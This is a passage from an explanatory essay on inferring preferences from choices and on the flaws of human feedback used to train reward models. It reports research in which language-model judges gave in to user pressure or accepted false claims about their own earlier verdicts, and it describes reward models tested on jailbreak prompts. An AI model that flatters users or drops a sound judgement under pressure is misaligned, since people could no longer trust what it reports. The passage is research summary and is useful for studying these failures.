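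0.06x + 0.36y = 1

The only solution is x = 10 and y = 10/9, so the chances are 10% and 90%. Aki's true share is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 in the first city and 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 in the second, where its observed share is only 0.14.

Each city gives one equation and each option adds one unknown, so the observer needs at least as many cities as options, and tastes must differ enough between the cities. For the list with Chiyo, the observer needs three cities. The method fails if the company tests different rules in different cities. Impossible results, such as a chance above 1, would show that some assumption is wrong, but not which one.

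### Pooling people with different preferences

Pooling can make consistent people look inconsistent even when choice sets have nothing to do with preferences. Suppose three colleagues rank their lunch options as follows:

- Ana: soup, salad, sandwich
- Ben: salad, sandwich, soup
- Cleo: sandwich, soup, salad

Suppose that, of three people, two choose soup over salad, two choose salad over sandwich, and two choose sandwich over soup. An observer who treats the majority as a single person will find a loop of preferences that no utility function fits. Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021) warn in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone’s Individual Preferences* that people who all follow one theory of choice can look, as a group, as if they follow a rival theory. A larger sample doesn't help, because the pattern really exists in the group.

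Pooling can also produce patterns that look like specific psychological effects. *Looking for Loss Aversion in Scanner Panel Data* examines the claim that shoppers react more strongly to a price above what they expect than to one below it. Differences in how much shoppers care about price can confound the estimates. Bargain hunters, for example, may expect low prices and react strongly to all prices, so the strongest reactions to unexpectedly high prices come from them.

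Differences in carelessness can look like differences in taste. Suppose two people answer according to the logit model, and A is worth 1 point more than B to both. One answers carefully, with a β of 3, and the other hurries, with a β of 1. An observer who assumes they are equally careless will conclude that the first person's preference for A over B is three times as strong. *Formal Models of Informal Processes* (2012) warns that ignoring such differences exaggerates how much tastes vary, especially among inexperienced consumers. The observer can check whether all of one person's weights are larger than the other's by the same factor, as they would be if only carelessness differed.

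When an experimenter assigns choice sets at random, pooling can explain violations of IIA but not of regularity. Researchers still disagree about particular cases. In *Reply to Davis-Stober et al*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) argued that pooling did not cause the context effects in their perceptual experiment.

The direct solution is to analyse each person separately. Harrison and Rutström (2009) point out in *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory* that controlling for traits lets people differ within one theory but does not let them follow different ones. One way to allow for that is to collect enough choices from each person to test the theories on that person's choices alone.

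### Mistakes or several preferences?

One person can also have several stable preferences, like a woman who drinks tea before important meetings and coffee on other days. An observer who doesn't know about the meetings has to decide whether the tea reflects a second preference or a mistake. *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) proposes a way to decide, which also works for choices pooled from many people.

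The observer can find the single ranking that explains the most choices and call the rest mistakes, or keep adding rankings until they explain every choice, which treats even mistakes as preferences. Liang takes a middle course by penalizing each ranking, so that the observer adds one only if it explains enough choices that would otherwise count as mistakes. The penalty is the number of mistakes the observer would expect at an error rate slightly higher than the true one.

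Liang applies this to data on 500 Danish households' purchases of six kinds of milk. The numbers below follow from the paper's results.

| Number of rankings | Households left unexplained | Extra households explained by the last ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | – |
| 2 | 79 | 100 |
| 3 | 26 | 53 |
| 4 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 |

An earlier analysis used all five rankings. But the fifth explains only eight households, and an error rate of 1.6% would produce eight mistakes. At an assumed error rate of 5%, a ranking must explain at least 25 households to be worth adding, so the observer should use only three rankings.

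Liang proves that, with enough data, the method finds the right number of rankings if mistakes are rare, there are few rankings, and the rankings often lead to different choices. The number it finds still depends on an error rate that the observer has to estimate. The obvious way to estimate it is to repeat questions.

Knowing how many rankings produced a set of choices isn't enough to identify them. If the observer can't tell which ranking produced each choice, then for any set of three or more rankings, a different set of the same size or smaller fits the choices too. Suppose some people rank three options as A, B, C, some as A, C, B, and some as C, B, A. The first and last of these rankings can explain every choice that the three groups make. To separate the groups, the observer needs to know who made each choice, or in what circumstances.

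### Passing a test with too few choices

A person's choices may contain no contradictions because there were too few chances for one to appear. If someone chooses at random from every pair of three options, six of the eight possible sets of answers fit some ranking, so this person has a 75% chance of passing a consistency test. The chance falls to 37.5% with four options (six pairs) and about 12% with five options (ten pairs).

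*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) calculates how many purchases are enough to detect a shopper who departs from utility maximisation by a given amount. It assumes that a small change in prices or income never causes a large change in what the shopper buys. With enough purchases at randomly drawn prices, any rule that fits the data must then be close to the shopper's real behaviour. If that behaviour is far from utility maximisation, no utility-maximising rule will fit the data, so the test will detect the departure.

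The number of purchases that guarantees detection grows very quickly as the departure shrinks. With four goods, halving the departure multiplies that number by at least 128. In the paper's simulations, halving the departure increased the number needed by only about 37%, but small departures still required large samples. Prices in the simulations also varied more than they usually do in real data, which made violations easier to detect.

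A pass-or-fail test is also less useful than a measure of how inconsistent someone is. Caradonna's *Preference Regression* (2023) argues that no theory will fit a rich enough set of choices perfectly, and proposes measuring the inconsistency in units such as money. Suppose someone would need 50 euros to accept flat B instead of A, and 30 euros to accept C instead of B. If money is worth the same to them whichever flat they have, they should need 80 euros to accept C instead of A. If they ask for 60, the inconsistency is 20 euros. However, Nitsch et al. (2022) found that measures of individual consistency had low reliability in eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total, so someone's score on one occasion is a poor guide to their score on another.

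### Finding the cause of a contradiction

An observer can separate most of these causes by randomising choice sets and repeating questions to the same person. To find out whether D really helps B, the observer can ask each person to choose between A and B several times, with D present a random half of the time and other questions in between. Switches between identical questions show how often the person makes mistakes. If D has an effect, people will also switch towards B more often than away from it when D is added.

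Measuring a small effect takes many answers. An observer needs about 460 answers with the decoy and 460 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 9.2 percentage points, the average in the original decoy experiments. Few people would answer 920 questions about flats, so the observer usually has to combine answers to a few repeated questions from each of many people. This can show that a context effect exists, but not exactly which people it affects.

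| Cause of the contradiction | What it looks like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The same person gives different answers to the same question, mostly when the options are close in value | Repeat questions with the same choice set, and use the rate of switching as the error rate |
| Missing attribute | The same few options cause contradictions again and again, whatever else is available | Ask people why they chose those options, record the attribute and see whether the contradictions disappear |
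| Mixed population | Each person is consistent, but the pooled choices violate IIA or form loops | Ask each person enough questions to analyse them separately; with random choice sets, regularity should still hold |
| Selection (choice-set confounding) | People who see different choice sets also differ in their traits, or in their choices from a set that everyone sees | Assign choice sets at random; if that is impossible, reweight or control for traits and see whether the effect shrinks |
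| True context effect | The same people switch in the same direction when a randomly assigned option appears, and switch back when it goes | Compare each person's choices with and without the option, and subtract the switching that occurs when nothing changes |

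## Context in the human feedback that trains AI systems

Companies that train chatbots on human feedback face the same problem as the flat-hunter's observer, with answers in place of flats. Annotators, people paid to judge outputs, mark the better of two answers to a prompt, and the reward model, usually a neural network, learns from their marks to give each answer a score r. For each comparison, training tries to reduce a loss:

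loss = −ln P, where P = 1 / (1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

P is the probability that the two-option logit model assigns to the annotator's choice. If the chosen answer scores 1 and the rejected one scores 0, P is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the loss would be 1.31, and training would move the two scores closer together.

This method keeps the logit model's assumptions: each answer has one score, regardless of who judges it or what appears beside it, and annotators' mistakes are independent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list more basic assumptions: that annotators have a preference at all, that the task captures it, and that pooling judgements from people who disagree recovers the truth. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adds that collecting a single judgement per pair makes sense only if a different annotator or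 a different wording would have served just as well. Single judgements also can't show whether an annotator would choose differently if asked again. Since the data consist of pairs, they can't identify context terms of the kind described earlier.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the annotator's instructions and a lapse of attention. In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather read about topics other than the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The reward model therefore scores information about the grant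 low, and the chatbot mentions it less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students miss advice they need to afford college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers ranks the answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. They assume unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally common, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower.

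To see why, consider the point at which training can no longer reduce the loss by changing any score. There, the average win rate that the model predicts for each answer equals its real average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must be in the same order as the real win rates. (The proof also allows for a penalty on large scores, which changes the scores but not their order.)

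Ranking by win rates can put an answer with a lower average utility first, even when most people prefer the better answer. Suppose 60% of annotators qualify for the grant, and the data contain three answers to a question about paying for college:

| Answer | Utility to the 60% who qualify | Utility to the 40% who don't | Average utility | Average win rate | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
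| Explains the grant | 10 | 3 | 7.2 | 60% | 1.24 |
| Clear tips on saving money | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 70% | 1.55 |
| Vague tips on saving money | 3 | 4 | 3.4 | 20% | 0 |

The grant answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. But the clear tips always beat the vague tips, so the clear tips have the highest average win rate, 70%. The reward model predicts that annotators will choose the clear tips over the grant answer 58% of the time, but they actually do so only 40% of the time.

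Without the vague tips in the data, the grant answer would rank first. The vague tips act as a decoy because every annotator finds them worse than the clear tips, but only some find them worse than the grant answer. Each annotator has a fixed ranking, so the effect comes entirely from pooling their preferences. The reward model satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) because it scores each answer separately, but its scores depend on which other answers were in the training data.

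Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If the 60% who qualify falsely marked the vague tips as better than the clear ones, the clear tips' average win rate would fall to 40% and the grant answer would rank first.

An answer's learned score doesn't depend on how strongly people prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is an answer's percentile among all the answers, averaged over the hidden contexts. If the grant answer were worth 1,000 to those who qualify instead of 10, its learned score would be the same. This isn't always a flaw, because giving extreme preferences their full weight could let a small group decide the outcome. The learned ranking matches the order of average utilities when hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. But in general, no method can recover that order from comparisons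 alone.

Ghafouri and colleagues place this result in a growing literature that treats some disagreement between annotators as a real difference in values. Proposals in this literature include personalised reward models and models that give each answer a range of scores. Ghafouri and colleagues object that this work still assumes every annotation expresses a preference. The mathematics of hidden context covers people who answer at random, but developers can't use it to decide whether a disagreement should be represented or discarded.

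### Two instructions in one dataset

In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons, annotators' choices depended on which of two instructions applied. They picked the more helpful and honest answer for half the comparisons and the less harmful one for the other half. When a reward model is trained on all the comparisons, its input doesn't include this context.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test paired a harmful answer with a safe one.

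| Training data and method | Scored the harmful answer higher | Picked the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both halves, range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both halves, range of scores, judged cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show a method called distributional preference learning, in which the model learns a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of one score. The spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context, so it would remain even with unlimited data. In one version of the method, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpful half and 77% on the harmless half, but only 53% on the two combined. This drop shows that some context is missing from the data, even if nobody recorded what it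 was.

Learning the spread helped only when the researchers used it cautiously, judging each answer by the score at the bottom 1% of its range. A very helpful but harmful answer scores high under one instruction and low under the other, so it does badly on this test. This caution makes sense when one of the hidden contexts is a safety instruction, but in the college example it could count against the grant answer, which some annotators love and others find useless. The experiment tested only the reward models' choices, not chatbots trained with those models.

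### Annotators who contradict themselves

Hidden context can also vary within one person. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets with ratings on a 100-point scale. They found cases where the same annotator had rated two very similar items, and counted the ratings as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 20% of 683 cases in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

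The PluriHarms figure is probably too high. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. In the three pairs that differed only in wording, 29% of ratings were more than 15 points apart and 17% were more than 30 apart. One annotator gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and zero to a reworded version.

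In PRISM, the researchers examined 44 cases where someone rated the same answer from the same chatbot inconsistently. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning responses from people with no real opinion. For example, one annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers based these labels largely on whether the content gave people anything to have an opinion about, so the labels are informed guesses about what the annotators were thinking.

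In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were just random noise, the two halves would have given about the same average ratings. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

This shows that a developer's choice of annotators matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent because the scale leaves little room to vary, which could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering leads to better reward models. A company also couldn't easily screen people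 in advance, since demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

Moral choices between two options are also unstable. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, including the years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and their history of violent crime. The results cover 404 people who passed attention checks and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session.

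Depending on the comparison, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's own usual answer. Answers were less stable when a comparison involved more trade-offs, as the logit model would predict. But they were also slightly less stable when people took longer to answer, so haste can't fully explain the instability.

Some people's weights seemed to change as well. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. They also trained models to predict each person's other choices. For the 153 people who were unstable in both their answers and their fitted models, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 who were stable in both. Predictions for the unstable group mostly got worse over time. Other participants came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they had worked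 out what mattered to them or because they were tired, and Keswani and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell which from choices alone.

### Swapped choices and flipped labels

Wu tested whether annotators would notice if someone reversed their judgement. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, choosing the better one and sometimes explaining why on the next page. In four of the 20 comparisons, that page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness". In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of the swaps.

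The 91% includes people who hadn't really changed their minds. In 69 cases the explanation fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to fit either. Only 42 explanations, about a fifth, clearly supported the swapped answer. An ordinary annotation site records the first click and doesn't swap the answers, so choice blindness by itself doesn't corrupt the data. But it suggests that many annotators care too little about the difference between two answers to notice a reversal. Wu's participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

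To test how much unreliable labels matter, Wu randomly flipped varying shares of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models of two sizes on the altered data. Flipping 30% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs by only 4.5 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved when 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Wu warns that developers who check only accuracy would miss this damage.

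The theory of the Borda count helps to explain the result. If a share s of labels flips at random, an answer that used to win with probability p now wins with probability

s + (1 − 2s) × p

If 20% of choices are flipped at random, a win rate of 70% becomes 62% and a win rate of 20% becomes 32%. All the win rates move towards 50%, but they stay in the same order as long as less than half of the choices are flipped. So with enough data, random flips make the reward model less confident without changing its ranking.

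Flips that aren't random can do much more harm than random ones. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, the smaller model reversed 40% of its preferences on new pairs, compared with about 20% when the flips were random. Context effects also mostly reverse choices between close options.

### AI judges are sensitive to context too

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of human annotators. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa et al., 2025) tested whether such judges satisfy IIA. Two Llama 3 models ranked answers A and B together with a third answer, C, and then with a different third answer, D. The table shows how often the models reversed their ranking of A and B.

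| Judge | Third answer listed last | Third answer listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 7.1% | 13.5% |

A and B stayed in the same order, so their own positions can't explain the reversals. Reversals were more common when the third answer came first, which randomness alone wouldn't explain, though some may have been random. These models read text in order, so the third answer can affect how they process A and B only when it comes first.

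When a judge scores one answer at a time, other answers can't affect the score. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether this helps by taking pairs of answers that four open models had already judged and rewriting the losing answer to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering without changing its content. The judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when choosing between the two, but their verdict changed only about 9% of the time when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

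Comparing answers directly also leads judges to see differences where none exist. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but judges who compared the answers directly declared a tie in only 2% to 7%. However, separate scores can miss small differences that a direct comparison would reveal.

The conversation is another source of context. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost never accepted this, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some models seemed to rely on rereading their own reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time, but 51.7% of the time when its first reply contained only its choice. Open pressure worked much better than deception, and the median model gave in 91% of the time when the user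 described its choice correctly but urged it to reconsider.

### Recording the context

The most direct remedy is to give the reward model the missing information. If the company in the college example recorded which annotators qualified for the grant, the reward model could rank the grant answer first for them and the clear tips first for everyone else.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split each judgement into two steps, first choosing a context and then comparing the answers within it. They built a dataset in which changing the context reverses which of two answers is better. Existing models often took only partial account of the stated context. A reward model trained on the new data judged answers in context better than GPT-4 did on the datasets they tested.

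Learning a separate reward for every context would need far more comparisons than learning a single reward. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) need fewer because they assume that context changes how much a feature matters but not the person's underlying priorities. For example, a robot's distance from a stove matters only when the stove is hot, but its owner's preference for safety over speed stays the same. The robot asks some questions to learn how heat affects the importance of distance, and others to learn how the owner trades off safety and speed. With simulated users, this took about a tenth as many questions as the alternatives.

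Both methods require someone to know which context matters. Distributional preference learning doesn't, but it only shows that annotators disagree about an answer, and a developer still has to find out why.

### Trusting some judgements less

A developer who suspects that a judgement is biased can give it less weight. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by changing β, the number that represents how reliably a person picks the better option. Developers usually use the same β for every judgement. Horter and colleagues instead have a language model estimate the probability D that a bias influenced the annotator's choice, and then set

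β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

The constant θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k controls how sharply β falls as D rises. A judgement that looks sound gets a β near 1, and one that looks biased gets a β near 0 and hardly affects the scores.

One example is a famous puzzle about Linda, a former student activist. Most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. D depends on both the question and the annotator's answer, so an annotator who answers correctly keeps a high β.

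The researchers tested the method on simulated annotators. In the larger of two tests, three labels for each question favoured the biased answer and one favoured the correct answer. A language model trained with a fixed β gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. When trained with the adjusted β instead, the model was correct 67.6% of the time.

One correct label can outweigh three biased ones if its β is more than three times as large as each of theirs. When two answers have equal scores, each label shifts the scores in proportion to its β, so the correct answer ends up ahead if the correct label's β exceeds the sum of the other three. With five biased labels, it would have to be more than five times as large, and accuracy with the adjusted β fell to 53.5%. If every label were biased, reducing their weight would leave nothing to learn from.

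The method's success depends on how accurately the judge estimates D. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected best, and by at most one point for the four where it did little better than guessing. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge's systematic errors, so the method still needed some knowledge of the right answers.

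Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences may be paternalistic. They reply that they do this only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the Linda puzzle, which has a correct answer, but it is much weaker for choosing who should get a kidney, because a model that discounts unusual answers to that question may be discounting someone's values.

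### Changing the question

A developer can try to influence people to choose in the way a preference model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit them better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a vehicle drives across a grid. Most moves cost a point, coins earn a point, and reaching the destination earns 50. Participants learned these rules and then compared short stretches of driving.

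A person could compare stretches of driving by partial return or by regret. Partial return is the total number of points earned within a stretch. Regret is how far the stretch falls short of the best possible driving, so it also depends on where the vehicle ends up. A vehicle that collects coins while driving away from the destination may do better on partial return but worse on regret. Most reward learning assumes that people use partial return, although the participants' choices were naturally closer to regret.

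The researchers tried three ways to move people towards one method or the other:

- **Showing the numbers.** Participants saw the partial return or the regret of each stretch beside it. Their choices moved clearly towards whichever number they saw. This is impossible in practice, because a developer who already knew the rewards wouldn't need to ask.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the numbers and use it in their choices. This also worked, but when they then judged a different game, only the training in partial return still had a clear effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret was too tiring.
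- **Rewording the question.** Some participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" This moved their choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

The new choices usually led to better reward functions, meaning that a computer player trained on them played almost perfectly more often. But training people to use partial return made the results worse in the original game, even though their choices fitted the model better. The groups in the training and rewording experiments had only nine or ten people each. In the main rewording experiment, the researchers also excluded 33 of 60 participants, mostly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, so the results may not apply to typical annotators.

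One objection is that this remedy shapes the preferences it is supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that they change only how a person uses their underlying reward function to choose, not the function itself. This answer is convincing for the game, where everyone learned the same rules and the researchers could check the inferred rewards against them.

The assumption that rewording a question leaves an annotator's underlying reward function unchanged is less convincing where nobody has supplied the rules. If people construct preferences when asked, as psychologists such as Slovic argue, there may be no such function. Wu even cites these psychologists' experiments as evidence that small changes in wording shift annotators' preferences. Rewording is fairly safe when annotators share a clear goal, such as finding the program that runs faster. But when they judge whether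 an answer is harmful or fair, the company that writes the question helps determine what they prefer.

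## Why choices alone cannot separate values from errors

A developer who discounts a biased judgement has to know which part of it is bias. Choices alone can't show this, because they depend both on what a person wants and on how they turn those wants into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the term "planner" for the process that turns a reward function into actions. A person's planner includes their good reasoning as well as their biases and slips. An observer sees only the behaviour that the reward function and planner produce together, and many different pairs produce the same behaviour.

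### One choice, many explanations

Suppose the flat-hunter takes C over A. Each of these pairs predicts the choice perfectly:

| Reward for C | Reward for A | Planner | Better flat for this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | C |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | A |
| 0 | 0 | Takes C, whatever the rewards are | Neither |

More choices don't help, because several explanations fit any behaviour even if, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer can give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and assume that the person maximises reward perfectly. The observer can also reverse the sign of that reward and assume that the person minimises it perfectly. Or the observer can set every reward to zero and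 write all of the behaviour into the planner. Every reward function fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and still produce the behaviour.

An adviser who can't rule out any reward function might do serious harm. If rewards range from −1 to 1, someone given the wrong flat can lose 2 points. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 point, and no other rule has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, that whatever a machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

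The same problem affects more plausible explanations than the flat-hunter being a perfect minimiser. A flat-hunter with a w of 0.56 prefers A to B by 0.16 points until the decoy D gives B a bonus of 0.5. If the bonus is part of the reward, this person is better off with B when D is on the market. If it is part of the planner, the bonus is an error caused by D, and they should still take A. Both accounts give the same choice probabilities for every choice set, so even choice data that identify the size of a context term can't show whether it is a value or an error.

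*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, points out that evidence never changes the relative probability of two theories that make the same predictions. Either theory therefore works for predicting a person's choices, but advising that person requires choosing between them.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

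1. Applying the planner to the reward produces the behaviour, and this takes only a few extra instructions. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. The maximiser, the minimiser and the indifferent agent each need a program for the behaviour plus a few instructions, such as "reward whatever this program does". They are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. The pair we want contains more information, because it has to separate bias from preference in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify how much of each person's price for each item was due to the digits.

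The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple recipe for separating preferences from biases. A simpler argument works without the conjecture. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the correct pair leaves the behaviour unchanged and lengthens the program by a couple of minus signs at most. A rule that always picks the shorter program would therefore choose between a person's values and their exact opposite based on a few characters, and the result could depend on the programming language.

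Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Measuring only the reward's simplicity ranks the indifferent agent first, because its reward is always zero, while measuring only the planner's simplicity ranks the maximiser very high. Counting the program's running time doesn't remove the problem either.

Yet people judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from behaviour alone, which they call normative assumptions. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money. Or she may want the opposite, to flatter him by losing, and call because his confidence has convinced her that he has the better cards. Knowing whether she was thinking about the cards or Bob's manner would help an observer identify her goal, but only if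 the observer could correctly interpret her thoughts.

### What remains unknown when the planner is known

Even an observer who knows the planner and has unlimited data cannot tell some reward functions apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which ones, both for demonstrations and for comparisons. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a fuller account for demonstrations by people who take a series of actions and care less about later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward is worth 90% as much if it comes one step later.

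If the person follows the logit model, two kinds of change to the reward function leave their behaviour unchanged. One is potential shaping, which adds points for reaching a situation and subtracts them afterwards, adjusted for discounting. For example, suppose a commuter who stops at a café on the way to work gets 9 extra points for arriving and loses 10 for leaving one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, these changes cancel because the later loss is worth 9 points on arrival. The other kind changes how the reward for an action depends on its outcome, but keeps the average the same. If a bus is on time half the time, adding 10 points when it is on time and subtracting 10 when it is late doesn't change how attractive the bus is.

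This ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Every reward function that fits the commuter's behaviour then ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order, so a robot can safely use any of these functions. If the person always acts perfectly, however, the observer learns which behaviour is best but usually not how the alternatives rank.

The ambiguity can do harm when something changes. A robot that plans with a discount factor of 0.89 values the loss on leaving the café at 8.9 points, so each visit seems to gain 0.1. This gain could be much larger, because the data put no limit on the size of the hidden points. If they are 9,000 and 10,000 instead of 9 and 10, each visit seems to gain 100 points, and the robot may put sending the commuter to the café ahead of everything else. Similarly, if the bus becomes punctual 51% of the time and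 the hidden points are 5,000 each way, the average reward for taking the bus rises by 100.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change, however small, in how actions lead to outcomes. It can also happen after any change in the discount factor, unless the person's actions make no difference to what happens next. They measure how much two reward functions disagree on a scale from 0, when both rank all behaviour in the same order, to 1. After the change, some pairs of reward functions that fit the old data are 1 apart. This is a worst case, and a learning method that favours small rewards would tend not to add 10,000 points to a café. But avoiding the error then depends on the preference for small rewards, which the observer didn't learn from the commuter's choices.

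### People who change their minds over time

Studies of human behaviour suggest that people don't discount at a constant rate. Hyperbolic discounting describes them better. In its simplest form, a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), someone can buy a gym membership at a cost of 1 point, exercise at a cost of 16, and then enjoy benefits worth 30. Going home is worth 0. Before buying, the whole plan is worth

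−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so it seems worthwhile. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

so they would rather go home. Someone who doesn't foresee this will buy the membership and never use it. An observer who assumes perfect choices and a constant discount factor has to conclude that the person doesn't mind paying for memberships, since otherwise it would have been better to go straight home.

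Skalse and Abate show that if people discount in any way other than at a constant rate, then in general we can't work out which behaviour is optimal for them, even if we know how they discount and have unlimited observations of their behaviour. "Optimal" is also ambiguous here, because the person wanted to exercise when they bought the gym membership but wants to go home once they are at the gym.

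### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Real observers have only a rough model of the planner. Skalse and Abate's longer paper gives the exact conditions under which an observer who assumes the logit model can tolerate an error. If the observer is wrong only about β, which measures how reliably people choose well, the inferred reward still ranks all behaviour correctly. An observer who only wants to find the best behaviour can tolerate any departure from the logit model, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and the best action is always the most likely one.

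Context effects can break that last condition. For example, the property agent's third flat made a flat-hunter with a w of 0.56 usually choose A, although C was better.

A slight error about the discount factor, or about how people think their actions lead to outcomes, can be far worse. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward may then have almost nothing to do with the true one. Small errors in measuring behaviour can also reverse the conclusion when people are nearly indifferent. The logit model predicts that a person picks A 50.25% of the time if A is better than B by 0.01 points, and 49.75% of the time if B is better by the same amount, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to confuse the two. I find this result less worrying, because Skalse and Abate say that such tiny rewards are unlikely, and because their measure scales each loss by the range of the person's rewards,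 so a reversed preference counts as serious even when the person would hardly notice.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They prove that a tiny error in the model of human behaviour can ruin the inference, but their proof relies on an unlikely coincidence. They start with a record of actions on a continuous scale, such as how far someone turns a steering wheel. They then suppose that the person has a quirk that, under certain rewards, makes them far more likely to take exactly the recorded actions. The quirk covers such a narrow range of actions that it barely changes the person's overall behaviour, but it completely changes the rewards inferred from the record.

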